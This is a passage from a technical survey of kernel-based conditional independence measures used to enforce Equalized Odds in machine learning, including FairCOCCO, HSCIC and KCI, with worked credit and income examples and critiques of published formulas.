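The second term is the part of the covariance between Ŷ and A that Y accounts for linearly. Subtracting it leaves the covariance between the residuals from the linear regressions of Ŷ on Y and A on Y. Dividing this covariance by the product of the residuals' standard deviations gives the partial correlation.

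The bank's original model satisfies Equalized Odds, although it approves 76% of group 0 and 55% of group 1. The covariance between approval and group is −0.0525. The part explained by Y is 0.159 × (−0.075) / 0.2275, which is also −0.0525, so the partial covariance is zero.

A linear regression on Y is enough there because Y is binary. Suppose instead that Y takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that A is 1 when Y is −1 or 1 and 0 when Y is 0. The perfect predictor Ŷ = Y satisfies Equalized Odds, but Ŷ² has a covariance of 2/9 with A. A linear regression on Y removes none of this covariance, because Y is uncorrelated with Ŷ². If the regression also includes Y², no covariance remains. A measure with rich features for the prediction therefore needs equally rich features for the outcome, or it will penalise accurate models.

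### The unnormalised operator

Replacing each covariance by a cross-covariance operator gives the conditional cross-covariance operator:

$$C_{\hat YA\mid Y}=C_{\hat YA}-C_{\hat YY}\,C_{YY}^{-1}\,C_{YA}.$$

Here C_YY is the covariance operator of Y's own features, and its inverse plays the part of 1/Var(Y). If the features of Y are rich enough, the operator delivers the average conditional covariance of any pair of functions in the two spaces:

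$$\langle f,\,C_{\hat YA\mid Y}\,g\rangle=\mathbb E_Y\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f(\hat Y),g(A)\mid Y)\big].$$

Gaps of opposite sign at different values of Y can cancel when averaged, so the measures below replace A with the pair Ä = (A, Y), whose kernel is the product of the kernels for A and Y.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, used this operator to test for discrimination. Their "conditional parity" requires a decision to be independent of a protected attribute given some other variable, and Equalized Odds is the case where that variable is the true outcome. They used 98,441 car insurance quotes for a single customer profile, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean driving record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, so only the zip code varied. They tested whether premiums depended on a neighbourhood's minority share given its risk, measured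 as the liability payout per insured car. For Allstate, the test rejected parity with a p-value below 0.001. Because premium and risk are both continuous, comparing rates between groups would have required binning them.

### The normalised operator

The size of C_{ŶÄ|Y} depends on the kernels as well as on the disparity, a weakness it shares with HSIC. Fukumizu and colleagues removed this dependence with a step like the one from covariance to correlation. They define the normalised cross-covariance operator V_{ŶA} through

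$$C_{\hat YA}=C_{\hat Y\hat Y}^{1/2}\;V_{\hat YA}\;C_{AA}^{1/2},$$

and then subtract the part that passes through Y:

$$V_{\hat YA\mid Y}=V_{\hat YA}-V_{\hat YY}V_{YA}=C_{\hat Y\hat Y}^{-1/2}\;C_{\hat YA\mid Y}\;C_{AA}^{-1/2}.$$

If each variable is a single number and the kernels are linear, V_{ŶA} is the ordinary correlation ρ_{ŶA}, and V_{ŶA|Y} is ρ_{ŶA} − ρ_{ŶY}ρ_{YA}, the numerator of the partial correlation.

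Normalising gives features with little variance the same weight as features with a lot, which helps detect subtle dependence. In a 2007 experiment with the unconditional version, Fukumizu and colleagues took two independent variables and rotated their joint distribution by a small angle, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated. With 200 points and a rotation of 4.5 degrees, a test based on HSIC missed the dependence in 92 of 100 samples, while one based on the normalised operator missed it in 20.

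Their main theorem is that

$$V_{\hat Y\ddot A\mid Y}=0\iff\hat Y\perp A\mid Y ,$$

under three assumptions. Each kernel must have a finite average self-similarity E[k(U, U)]. The product of the kernels on Ŷ, A and Y must be characteristic. Finally, functions in the RKHS of Y, together with constants, must be able to approximate any function of Y with finite variance. Liu and colleagues restate the theorem with only a characteristic kernel on the pair (A, Y), which leaves out part of this. The omission does no harm in their method, because Gaussian kernels meet all three assumptions.

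The squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm D = ‖V_{ŶÄ|Y}‖² turns the operator into a number. Fukumizu and colleagues also prove that D does not depend on the kernels, provided they are rich enough, the variables have suitable densities and the operators have finite norms. With A paired with Y, their formula simplifies to

$$D=\mathbb E_{A,Y}\left[\int\frac{\big(p(\hat y\mid A,Y)-p(\hat y\mid Y)\big)^2}{p(\hat y)}\,d\hat y\right].$$

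For each combination of attribute and outcome, this compares the distribution of predictions with the distribution for everyone who has that outcome. The differences are squared before averaging, so they cannot cancel. The earlier model approves 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group 0, and 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 1. For each outcome, both groups' approval rates are 15 points from the average, and the bank approves half of all applicants, so D = 2 × 0.15²/0.5 = 0.09.

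Fukumizu and colleagues' measure pairs both variables with the outcome Y, though their theorem requires pairing only one. Pairing only one is better when Y is continuous, because including Y in both pairs leaves the joint distribution without a density and makes the norm infinite for any model that violates Equalized Odds.

A kernel-free value also has the drawback of ignoring how far apart the predictions are. Suppose a bank's credit limits are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and that among people with the same outcome and group they vary within a $100 window. Let the two groups be equally large at every outcome. Then D is 50 whether one group's window begins $100 above the other's, just far enough that the two don't overlap, or $1,000 above. D measures how easily one could use the predictions to tell the groups apart, and a consistent small gap can make this as easy as a large one.

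### The FairCOCCO estimator

FairCOCCO, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates D from n people and adds it to the training loss. The calculation has four steps.

1. Compute an n × n matrix of similarities for each of Ŷ, A and Y with a Gaussian kernel. Multiply the matrices for A and Y entry by entry to get the one for Ä.
2. Centre the matrices for Ŷ, Ä and Y, as in HSIC, to get G_Ŷ, G_Ä and G_Y.
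3. Turn each G into $R=G\,(G+\varepsilon nI)^{-1}$, with ε = 10⁻⁴.
4. Combine the results in three traces:

$$\hat D=\mathrm{Tr}\big[R_{\hat Y}R_{\ddot A}\big]-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[R_{\hat Y}R_{\ddot A}R_Y\big]+\mathrm{Tr}\big[R_{\hat Y}R_YR_{\ddot A}R_Y\big].$$

The third step is normalisation, which replaces each eigenvalue g of G with g/(g + εn) in R. The new eigenvalue is close to 1 when g is much larger than εn and close to 0 when g is much smaller. R therefore keeps the directions in which a variable's features vary but reduces the differences in how much they vary. Without ε, the tiny eigenvalues from sampling noise would count as much as the large ones.

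R_Y is also the matrix that kernel ridge regression uses for prediction. Multiplying it by a centred list of n numbers gives the fitted values from a regression of those numbers on Y, so I − R_Y gives the residuals. The three traces therefore combine into one:

$$\hat D=\mathrm{Tr}\big[R_{\hat Y}(I-R_Y)\,R_{\ddot A}(I-R_Y)\big].$$

A measure built from the conditional cross-covariance operator is large when the parts of Ŷ and Ä that Y cannot explain vary together. It is slower to compute than HSIC because it requires matrix inversions.

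Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the kernel-free value if ε goes to zero more slowly than n^(−1/3) as n grows. FairCOCCO keeps ε fixed, so its estimate still depends partly on the kernel. The table gives values for the model with D = 0.09, using the same bandwidth σ for every variable. The last column gives the estimate from a sample whose approval rates exactly match the model's.

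| Bandwidth | Unnormalised, ‖C_{ŶÄ\|Y}‖² | Normalised, D | FairCOCCO estimate, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| σ = 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

With σ = 10, the feature that distinguishes the four combinations of group and outcome has a variance far below ε, so the third step removes most of it. The estimate falls by a factor of about 17, far less than the unnormalised measure, which falls by a factor of about 500,000.

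Liu and colleagues set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of people, so that it scales with the data. This rule fails for an unbalanced binary variable because more than half of all pairs have the same value, which makes the median distance zero. One remedy is the equal-or-not kernel, the limit of the Gaussian kernel as σ approaches zero.

Leaving out Y turns the penalty into one for demographic parity, and swapping Y and Ŷ turns it into one for calibration. In the demographic parity case, the population value is the mean square contingency, which for categorical variables is the chi-squared statistic divided by n. This value is never smaller than the mutual information between Ŷ and A, so a low value guarantees low mutual information.

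### The FairCOCCO score

D has no upper limit, as the credit-limit example suggests, and Liu and colleagues wanted a number that people could compare across tasks. Their FairCOCCO score divides D by the variation that remains in each variable once Y is known:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\|V_{\hat Y\ddot A\mid Y}\|^2}{\|V_{\hat Y\hat Y\mid Y}\|\;\|V_{\ddot A\ddot A\mid Y}\|}.$$

When the variables are single numbers, the kernels are linear, and A replaces Ä, this quantity equals the squared partial correlation. The denominators are then 1 − ρ²_{ŶY} and 1 − ρ²_{AY}, which V_{ŶA|Y} does not include.

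The score lies between 0 and 1 because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the trace of a product of two matrices is at most the product of their Hilbert-Schmidt norms. Liu and colleagues apply it to the two factors of D̂:

$$\hat D\le\|R_{\hat Y}-R_{\hat Y}R_Y\|\;\|R_{\ddot A}-R_{\ddot A}R_Y\| .$$

They then use the right-hand side as the denominator of the score. But these norms are not the ones in the definition. In the single-number case they are the square roots of 1 − ρ²_{ŶY} and 1 − ρ²_{AY}. Both versions of the score stay between 0 and 1, but for the model with D = 0.09 the definition gives about 0.085 and the computing formula gives about 0.073. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

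Even the worst possible violation of Equalized Odds may score below 1. If the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, a model that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other violates Equalized Odds as much as any model can, but it scores only 0.71. This is because the pair (A, Y) can still vary in two independent ways once Y is known, and a binary prediction can match only one of them. The maximum score falls further as A includes more attributes. Adding two irrelevant binary attributes to A, again with all combinations equally common, lowers the score of the model with D = 0.09 from 0.085 to 0.032, while D stays the same.

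For continuous predictions, the score also depends heavily on ε. The features of Ŷ can vary in infinitely many directions, and each contributes fully to ‖V_{ŶŶ|Y}‖ as ε approaches zero. The denominator grows without limit, so the score tends to zero for every model with a finite D. Scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same data, attributes, kernels and ε. The training loss avoids these problems because Liu and colleagues penalise D̂ and use the score for reporting.

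### One penalty for several attributes

FairCOCCO treats a vector of attributes as a single A, and it can multiply kernels of different types, such as a Gaussian for age and the equal-or-not kernel for marital status. R_Ä stays an n × n matrix and the loss contains one penalty with one weight λ, however many attributes there are. For example, Liu and colleagues protect sex, race and age together in a set of US census records, treating age as continuous.

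The bank in the earlier example approves 90% of the younger men and older women who would repay, but 50% of the older men and younger women who would. Suppose half of all applicants would default, and the bank approves 20% of these applicants in each group. D is then zero when A is sex alone or age alone, but about 0.08 when A includes both.

If one Gaussian kernel covers the whole vector, the in units of each attribute matter because the kernel adds up squared differences across attributes. With age in years, sex coded as 0 or 1 and σ = 15, a man and a woman of the same age have a similarity of 0.998. ε limits how far normalising can compensate for this, so it is safer to standardise the attributes first or give each its own bandwidth.

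### Kernel regression with a conditional penalty

FairCOCCO trains neural networks by gradient descent, whereas Perez-Suay, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Kernel Regression Through Cross-Covariance Operators*, use the conditional operator in kernel regression, both to measure violations of Equalized Odds and as a penalty. Their paper builds on the HSIC regressions of 2017 and 2019, which aimed at demographic parity and had two of the same authors. They treat Gaussian variables first and then the general operator, for which they expect a closed-form solution that extends to kernel models.

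In the linear case the solution is easy to derive. Take centred matrices X of features and **A** of sensitive attributes and a centred vector Y of outcomes. Let **A**_⊥ contain the residuals of **A** after a linear regression on Y. The conditional covariance between the predictions XW and the attributes is then $\frac1n W^\top X^\top\mathbf A_\perp$, and the objective is

$$\min_W\;\|Y-XW\|^2+\gamma\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\,\|\mathbf A_\perp^\top XW\|^2 ,$$

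with the solution

$$\hat W=\Big(X^\top X+\gamma I+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}\,X^\top\mathbf A_\perp\mathbf A_\perp^\top X\Big)^{-1}X^\top Y .$$

This is the 2017 formula with **A** replaced by its residuals from a regression on Y. The change removes the penalty on perfect prediction, because these residuals are uncorrelated with Y.

When A is not paired with Y, the linear penalty controls only the conditional covariance averaged over Y. This is enough for jointly Gaussian variables, because their conditional covariance is the same at every value of Y, so gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel in the average. For other distributions, A needs to be paired with Y.

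For a kernel model, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), let K be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs and let B = (I − R_Y)G_Ä(I − R_Y). With a linear kernel on the predictions, the penalty is a quadratic function of their values on the training data, and the same calculation gives

$$\alpha=\Big(K+\gamma I+\frac{\lambda}{n^2}BK\Big)^{-1}Y .$$

As with HSIC, a linear kernel on the predictions controls only their average, here among people with the same outcome.

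Another weakness of the quadratic penalty is that a model can reduce it without changing anyone's rank. Halving the spread of the predictions around their mean cuts the penalty to a quarter, but if the bank approves the top 30% of scores, it still approves the same people. The normalised variant also divides by the variance of the predictions, so rescaling them doesn't change the penalty. This makes the penalty a ratio of two quadratic functions, and the simple formula for α no longer applies.

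### The Gaussian process reading

Perez-Suay and colleagues also interpret their operators in terms of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its covariance function k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other before any outcomes are known. Ordinary kernel ridge regression returns the most probable function under such a prior, once the data have been taken into account. Li and colleagues showed in 2019 that an HSIC penalty amounts to a different prior, which makes unfair functions less probable in advance. On the training inputs, the covariance changes from K to

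$$(K^{-1}+\delta B)^{-1},\qquad \delta=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma n^2},$$

where B for HSIC is the centred similarity matrix of the attributes. This reading gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and it allows the user to choose kernel parameters by how probable they make the observed outcomes, in place of cross-validation.

The conditional penalty is harder to interpret as a prior because its matrix B contains R_Y, which depends on the observed outcomes. A prior should be specified without using those outcomes. The most probable function still solves the penalised regression, but the probability of the outcomes under this prior can no longer be interpreted in the usual way as a guide to the kernel parameters.

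Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, point out another limitation, which is that the 2023 Gaussian process version has no out-of-sample extension, meaning no rule for predictions about people outside the training data. A bank could not use such a model for new applicants. The limitation seems to lie in that formulation and not in the penalty itself. Li and colleagues proved that the HSIC prior extends to the whole function, with the covariance

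$$k(x,x')-k_x^\top\,(BK+\delta^{-1}I)^{-1}B\,k_{x'} ,$$

where k_x lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. The algebra works equally well with the conditional B, and a new applicant's covariances then require only that applicant's features, not A or Y.

Störck and colleagues transform the kernel features instead of adding a penalty. They fit a regression that predicts the attribute A from the features, remove the direction it finds, and repeat. The resulting transformation can also be applied to people outside the training data. Because it removes information about A without regard to Y, it can also remove information that a model satisfying Equalized Odds could use.

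### Partial least squares

De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, apply the conditional covariance to features instead of predictions. Partial least squares compresses many inputs into a few components Xw, choosing each to have as much covariance with the outcome as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The version for Equalized Odds, which they credit to the 2023 paper, subtracts a penalty:

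$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\mathrm{Cov}(Xw,Y)^2-\lambda\,\|C_{Xw,A\mid Y}\|^2 .$$

If the components together are independent of A given Y, any prediction computed from them satisfies Equalized Odds, so the bank could train several models on the same components without another penalty. The linear objective does not ensure this independence. It leaves A unpaired, so opposite gaps can cancel, and it controls only covariances, so a non-linear model could still recover information about A. De-Diego and colleagues propose a kernel version for the non-linear case.

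They find each w by gradient steps and explain that the penalty makes a closed form harder to obtain. The linear problem is simpler than that suggests. Both terms are quadratic in w, so the first component is the leading eigenvector of

$$X^\top\big(YY^\top-\lambda\,\mathbf A_\perp\mathbf A_\perp^\top\big)X ,$$

and each later component solves the same problem among directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

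The reported measurements of the components are for the demographic parity version, which penalises the plain covariance with the sensitive attribute A. In a 2025 test on census data for predicting income, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the components' squared covariance with A from 0.135 to 0.002 and with income from 0.32 to 0.20. The squared covariance with income could fall less under the conditional penalty, which allows components to keep information about A that comes through income itself.

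## The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion

The operator-based measures give one number for all outcomes, so a bank can learn that its model violates Equalized Odds but not for which outcomes. The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) is a function of the outcome. At each value y, it measures how far Ŷ and A are from being independent among people with Y = y. Averaging it over Y gives a penalty for training.

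### Conditional mean embeddings

HSCIC compares average feature vectors at a given outcome. The conditional mean embedding of Ŷ at y is

$$\mu_{\hat Y\mid y}=\mathbb E[\phi(\hat Y)\mid Y=y].$$

By the reproducing property, ⟨f, μ_{Ŷ|y}⟩ = E[f(Ŷ) | Y=y] for every function f in the RKHS.

A sample rarely allows this average for a continuous Y, whose values seldom repeat. Kernel ridge regression gets around this by predicting the feature vector of Ŷ from Y. It looks for the function F that minimises

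$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(\hat y_i)-F(y_i)\|^2+\lambda'\|F\|^2 ,$$

where a larger ridge parameter λ′ makes F smoother. The solution is a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors:

$$\hat\mu_{\hat Y\mid y}=\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i(y)\,\phi(\hat y_i),\qquad \beta(y)=(K_Y+n\lambda' I)^{-1}k_Y(y).$$

K_Y is the matrix of similarities between the training outcomes, and k_Y(y) lists the similarity of each training outcome to y.

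Suppose the outcome is income and a sample contains three people. The table gives their weights for y = $25,000, an income that none of them has, using a Gaussian kernel with σ = $10,000.

| True income | Predicted income | Weight, λ′ = 0.01 | Weight, λ′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $24,000 | 0.498 | 0.460 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | 0.638 | 0.473 |
| $40,000 | $36,000 | −0.126 | −0.019 |

With λ′ = 0.01, the estimated average prediction for people who earn $25,000 is the weighted average of the predictions, about $26,550. The weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. With λ′ = 0.1 they sum to 0.91, which lowers the estimate to $24,550.

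For a categorical outcome and the equal-or-not kernel, each of the n_y people with outcome y gets weight 1/(n_y + nλ′) and everyone else gets weight zero. The estimate is therefore the ordinary average for that outcome, shrunk slightly towards zero.

Earlier work defined the embedding through the operator C_{ŶY}C_{YY}^{-1}. Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, point out that this inverse often doesn't exist. The operator definition also assumes that E[f(Ŷ) | Y=y], as a function of y, belongs to the RKHS of Y, which can fail when the outcome is continuous and the kernel is Gaussian. Park and Muandet define the embedding directly as a conditional expectation, so they need a kernel on Y only for estimation.

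### Definition and zero theorem

Park and Muandet define HSCIC as the distance between the joint embedding of Ŷ and A at y and the product of their separate embeddings:

$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(y)=\big\|\mu_{\hat YA\mid y}-\mu_{\hat Y\mid y}\otimes\mu_{A\mid y}\big\|,\qquad \mu_{\hat YA\mid y}=\mathbb E[\phi(\hat Y)\otimes\psi(A)\mid Y=y].$$

The distance is not squared. Its square is the HSIC between Ŷ and A among people with outcome y.

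They prove that if the product of the kernels on Ŷ and A is characteristic, then

$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(Y)=0\ \text{ with probability 1}\iff \hat Y\perp A\mid Y .$$

Gaussian kernels on both variables are enough for the theorem. It doesn't require a kernel on Y or pairing A with Y, because HSCIC never sums covariances across outcomes.

Suppose the outcome is how much of a loan an applicant would repay, and the two groups are equally large at each outcome. With the equal-or-not kernel on Ŷ and A, HSCIC(y) is half the gap between the groups' approval rates at outcome y, whichever group has the higher rate.

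| Would repay | Share of applicants | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Covariance of Ŷ and A | HSCIC(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 25% | 40% | 60% | +0.050 | 0.10 |
| Everything | 50% | 90% | 80% | −0.025 | 0.05 |

The average covariance is zero, but the average HSCIC is 0.05. HSCIC is never negative, so gaps at different outcomes cannot cancel in its average.

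Averaging HSCIC(y)² instead puts more weight on large gaps. If two outcomes are equally common and the groups are the same size, a model with a 15-point gap at both outcomes has the same average HSCIC as a model with a 30-point gap at one and none at the other, but the second model's average HSCIC² is twice as large. The square is also smooth at zero, which suits gradient descent.

The values in the last column of the table are comparable because the groups are equally large at each outcome. In general, with two groups and the same kernels,

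$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(y)=2\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\,|\Delta_y| ,$$

where π_y is group 1's share of the people with outcome y and Δ_y is the gap in approval rates. As with HSIC, a low value may therefore only mean that one group is rare: a 30-point gap gives 0.15 for equal groups, but less than 0.03 when one of them makes up 5% of the people.

For two groups, Park and Muandet's maximum conditional mean discrepancy avoids this dependence on group sizes. It is the distance between the groups' own embeddings at each outcome y, and it extends the separate MMD for each outcome to continuous outcomes. Its witness function, the difference between the embeddings scaled to unit norm, shows which predictions are more common in each group. The comparison works only at outcomes that occur in both groups.

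### Estimating HSCIC

The weights β(y) depend on the outcomes alone, so the same weights can estimate all three embeddings. Let K and L be the matrices of similarities between people's predictions and between their attributes, let ⊙ multiply two matrices or vectors entry by entry, and write β for β(y). Expanding the squared distance gives Park and Muandet's estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSCIC}}{}^2(y)=\beta^\top(K\odot L)\beta-2\,\beta^\top\big[(K\beta)\odot(L\beta)\big]+(\beta^\top K\beta)(\beta^\top L\beta).$$

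If every weight were 1/n, this would be the usual HSIC estimate. HSCIC is in effect an HSIC in which people with outcomes near y count for more. For training, the penalty is the average over the sample:

$$\hat D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\widehat{\mathrm{HSCIC}}{}^2(y_i).$$

In a 2020 simulation with 500 points, Park and Muandet estimated HSCIC between two variables across the values of a third. The estimate stayed close to zero everywhere when the two were conditionally independent. It was positive when one variable included 0.2 times the other, and larger when the multiplier was 0.4.

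The theorem does not need a kernel on Y, but the estimate depends heavily on one. With a very wide bandwidth, all outcomes look alike, so the weights are almost equal and the penalty approaches HSIC, which penalises the perfect predictor. With a very narrow bandwidth and a continuous outcome, each person is similar only to themselves and has the single weight s = 1/(1 + nλ′). For Gaussian kernels on Ŷ and A, the estimate is then s²(1 − s)² whatever the model predicts, so its gradient is zero.

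Ridge shrinkage causes another error, which is largest at rare outcomes. A model that predicts the same value for everyone satisfies Equalized Odds, but if the weights sum to s, its estimated squared HSCIC is (1 − s)²βᵀLβ instead of zero. With the equal-or-not kernel, λ′ = 0.01 and an outcome shared by 1% of people, half of them from each group, s is ½ and the estimate is 0.031. That is larger than the true squared HSCIC for a 30-point gap between equally sized groups, which is 0.0225. Dividing the weights by their sum removes this error for constant predictions.

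### Counterfactually invariant prediction

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues use HSCIC as a training penalty in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, but for a causal goal. They want a prediction to have the same distribution as it would if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. Changing someone's sex in this sense also changes whatever sex affects, such as occupation, so leaving sex out of the inputs is not enough.

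No dataset contains these alternative lives, so the method replaces the causal goal with a conditional independence. Let W be the other observed variables relevant to the comparison. Let S be a valid adjustment set, meaning variables that block every non-causal path between (A, W) and Y in the causal graph without blocking the causal ones. Quinzan and colleagues prove that

$$\hat Y\perp (A,W)\mid S$$

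makes the prediction counterfactually invariant. The proof assumes that the causal graph is known. It also assumes that the variables in W have no causes outside A and W except their own random noise, and that their values and causes together determine this noise. The training loss is then

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSCIC}(\hat Y,(A,W)\mid S).$$

To choose λ, they suggest training without the penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up, and searching for the largest λ that reduces accuracy by no more than that amount.

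The method conditions on S, whereas Equalized Odds conditions on the true outcome. In an experiment on predicting income from census data, S contains race and nationality, and the penalty covers age, gender, marital status, education and work. The perfect predictor would be penalised because income varies with education among people of the same race and nationality. The condition is also very strict. If the model has no inputs besides these variables, its prediction at a fixed race and nationality is a function of the penalised variables, and can be independent of them only if it is constant. A model that fully met the condition could therefore use only race and nationality to make its predictions.

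To use the method for Equalized Odds, one would replace S with Y and penalise dependence on A alone. Park and Muandet's estimator would also be safer. Quinzan and colleagues print a different middle term, −2(βᵀKβ)(βᵀLβ) when all the weights are the same, and the result is no longer a squared distance. Suppose that, among people with a given outcome, 20% are in group 1, and the model approves 25% of group 0 and nobody in group 1. With the equal-or-not kernel, the squared HSCIC is 0.0064, but the printed formula gives −0.022, so minimising it could reward this disparity.

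### When the causal aim gives Equalized Odds

Whether a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies Equalized Odds depends on how the data arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proves that it does if the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease causes test results. In the paper's graph, the part of the test results that A does not affect is linked to A only through the disease. That part, and any prediction based on it, is therefore independent of A among people with the same disease status.

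The result changes if the inputs cause the outcome and an unobserved factor influences both the outcome and A. The part of the inputs that A does not affect is then independent of A in the whole population, so an invariant predictor satisfies demographic parity. Among people with the same outcome, however, that part of the inputs and A are usually dependent. For example, someone whose inputs made a bad outcome likely but who had a good one probably benefited from the unobserved factor, which is also related to A.

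Veitch and colleagues therefore choose their penalty according to the causal graph. They penalise the overall MMD between groups if there is an unobserved common cause, and a separate MMD for each outcome if the outcome causes the inputs. They warn that the wrong choice may fail to produce invariance or discard more information than necessary.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify another setting that leads to Equalized Odds, where A and Y both affect who enters the dataset. For instance, a hospital may have laboratory results mostly for patients who are ill or wealthy. Under their assumptions, counterfactual invariance is then equivalent to Equalized Odds. If A instead distorts the recorded outcome, as when police are more likely to record crimes by one group, counterfactual invariance is equivalent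 to demographic parity.

They checked this in 2023 on census data with a simulated sensitive attribute, using a predictor built to be counterfactually invariant.

| Source of bias | Equalized Odds difference | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and Y affect who enters the data | −0.002 | 0.132 |
| A distorts the recorded outcome | 0.091 | −0.0005 |

These equivalences assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions alone guarantees a minimum probability that a decision would stay the same if A changed. For example, suppose a model approves half of each group at every outcome, and so satisfies Equalized Odds. The same data could arise if changing A would leave every decision the same or if it would reverse every decision. In the second case,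 the people who gain approval exactly offset those who lose it.

Quinzan and colleagues accept this result but aim for equal distributions of predictions, which is weaker than requiring the same prediction for each individual. Under their additional assumptions, conditional independence guarantees this weaker requirement. A low HSCIC given Y is evidence about Equalized Odds even without those assumptions, but a causal interpretation also requires a defensible causal graph.

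### Regressions during training

According to Pogodin and colleagues, HSCIC involves three regressions, which predict the features of Ŷ, of A and of the pair (Ŷ, A) from Y. Only the regression for A can be done before training, because the targets of the other two depend on the model's predictions, which change with every update.

Sharing the weights saves part of this work. With a fixed kernel on Y and a fixed λ′, one could compute the weights for the whole dataset once, but using them would still require new predictions for everyone after each update. Training on small batches avoids that, but each batch has different outcomes and needs its own matrix inverse. The regression must also estimate how predictions vary with Y from perhaps a few hundred people. The best λ′ and bandwidth may change during training, because a model that at first predicts nearly the same value for everyone may later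 follow Y closely.

The time to compute an exact inverse grows with the cube of the batch size, and Quinzan and colleagues report that the penalty slowed training by factors ranging from two to several hundred. Measures based on Daudin's one-sided condition take less computation because they need only one regression, which is done before training.

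## Measures built from regression residuals: KCI and CIRCE

A residual is the part of a variable that a regression on Y leaves unexplained. For age, it is how much older or younger someone is than the average person with the same outcome. If a model satisfies Equalized Odds, the residuals of Ŷ and A have zero covariance, so people who are unusually old for their outcome do not tend to get higher or lower predictions. KCI and CIRCE apply this check to feature vectors, which lets them also detect non-linear dependence. KCI computes residuals for both Ŷ and A, while CIRCE computes them only for A, which stays fixed as the model learns.

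### Covariance between residuals

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed the simplest measure of this kind. Let f̂(y) and ĝ(y) be estimates of the average Ŷ and the average A among people with outcome y, from any regression method. The generalised covariance measure multiplies each person's two residuals and compares the average product with its standard error:

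$$R_i=\big(\hat y_i-\hat f(y_i)\big)\big(a_i-\hat g(y_i)\big),\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt n\;\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)} .$$

If Equalized Odds holds and the regressions are accurate enough, T is close to a standard normal variable in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of a violation at the 5% level. Suppose the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, and a bank approves 60% of repayers in group 0, 90% of repayers in group 1 and half of the defaulters in each group. The average product is 0.0375 and its standard deviation is 0.23, so T is typically about 0.16√n, which is 1.6 for 100 applicants and 7.3 for 2,000. A sample of 100 is therefore too small to detect the gap reliably.

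The residuals should be uncorrelated, but they need not be independent. The bank's original model satisfies Equalized Odds by approving 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The residual of Ŷ is 0.1 or −0.9 for a repayer and 0.8 or −0.2 for a defaulter. The residual of A is −0.38 or 0.62 for a repayer and −0.71 or 0.29 for a defaulter. Either residual is enough to identify whether the applicant would repay, so the two are dependent despite having zero covariance. An HSIC between them would be positive and penalise a fair model. Shah and Peters give a continuous example of the same problem, in which the spread of two variables increases as a third moves away from zero.

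When Ŷ or A has several components, the measure takes the largest |T| over all pairs. It still averages over outcomes, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel. It also detects only linear dependence, so it can miss a model that gives lower scores to both the young and the old.

### KCI

Pairing A with Y addresses the first weakness, and feature vectors address the second. In *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012) combined the two in a significance test known as KCI. The normalised operator of Fukumizu and colleagues already measured conditional dependence, but nobody knew how its estimate was distributed under conditional independence. Tests based on it therefore had to shuffle the data among people with similar outcomes, which requires large samples.

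To compute KCI, start with the centred similarity matrices G_Ŷ, G_Ä and G_Y, where Ä is the pair (A, Y). The matrix

$$Q=\varepsilon\,(G_Y+\varepsilon I)^{-1}$$

gives the residuals from a kernel ridge regression on Y, like I − R_Y in FairCOCCO's estimate. Applying it to both sides of a similarity matrix gives the inner products between people's residual feature vectors. The statistic multiplies the two residual matrices entry by entry and adds up the results:

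$$T_{\mathrm{KCI}}=\frac1n\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(Q\,G_{\hat Y}\,Q)\,(Q\,G_{\ddot A}\,Q)\big].$$

KCI is large when people with similar residuals for Ä also tend to have similar residuals for Ŷ. FairCOCCO's estimate has nearly the same form, but it first normalises the matrices for Ŷ and Ä. KCI omits this normalisation, which avoids two extra matrix inverses but makes its value depend on the kernels and bandwidths, as HSIC's does.

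Zhang and colleagues showed that, under conditional independence, the statistic approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Their proof has a gap when the regressions are estimated from data, as He and colleagues point out and Zhang and colleagues have acknowledged. The gap affects significance tests more than penalties, because training uses the statistic's value and not its distribution.

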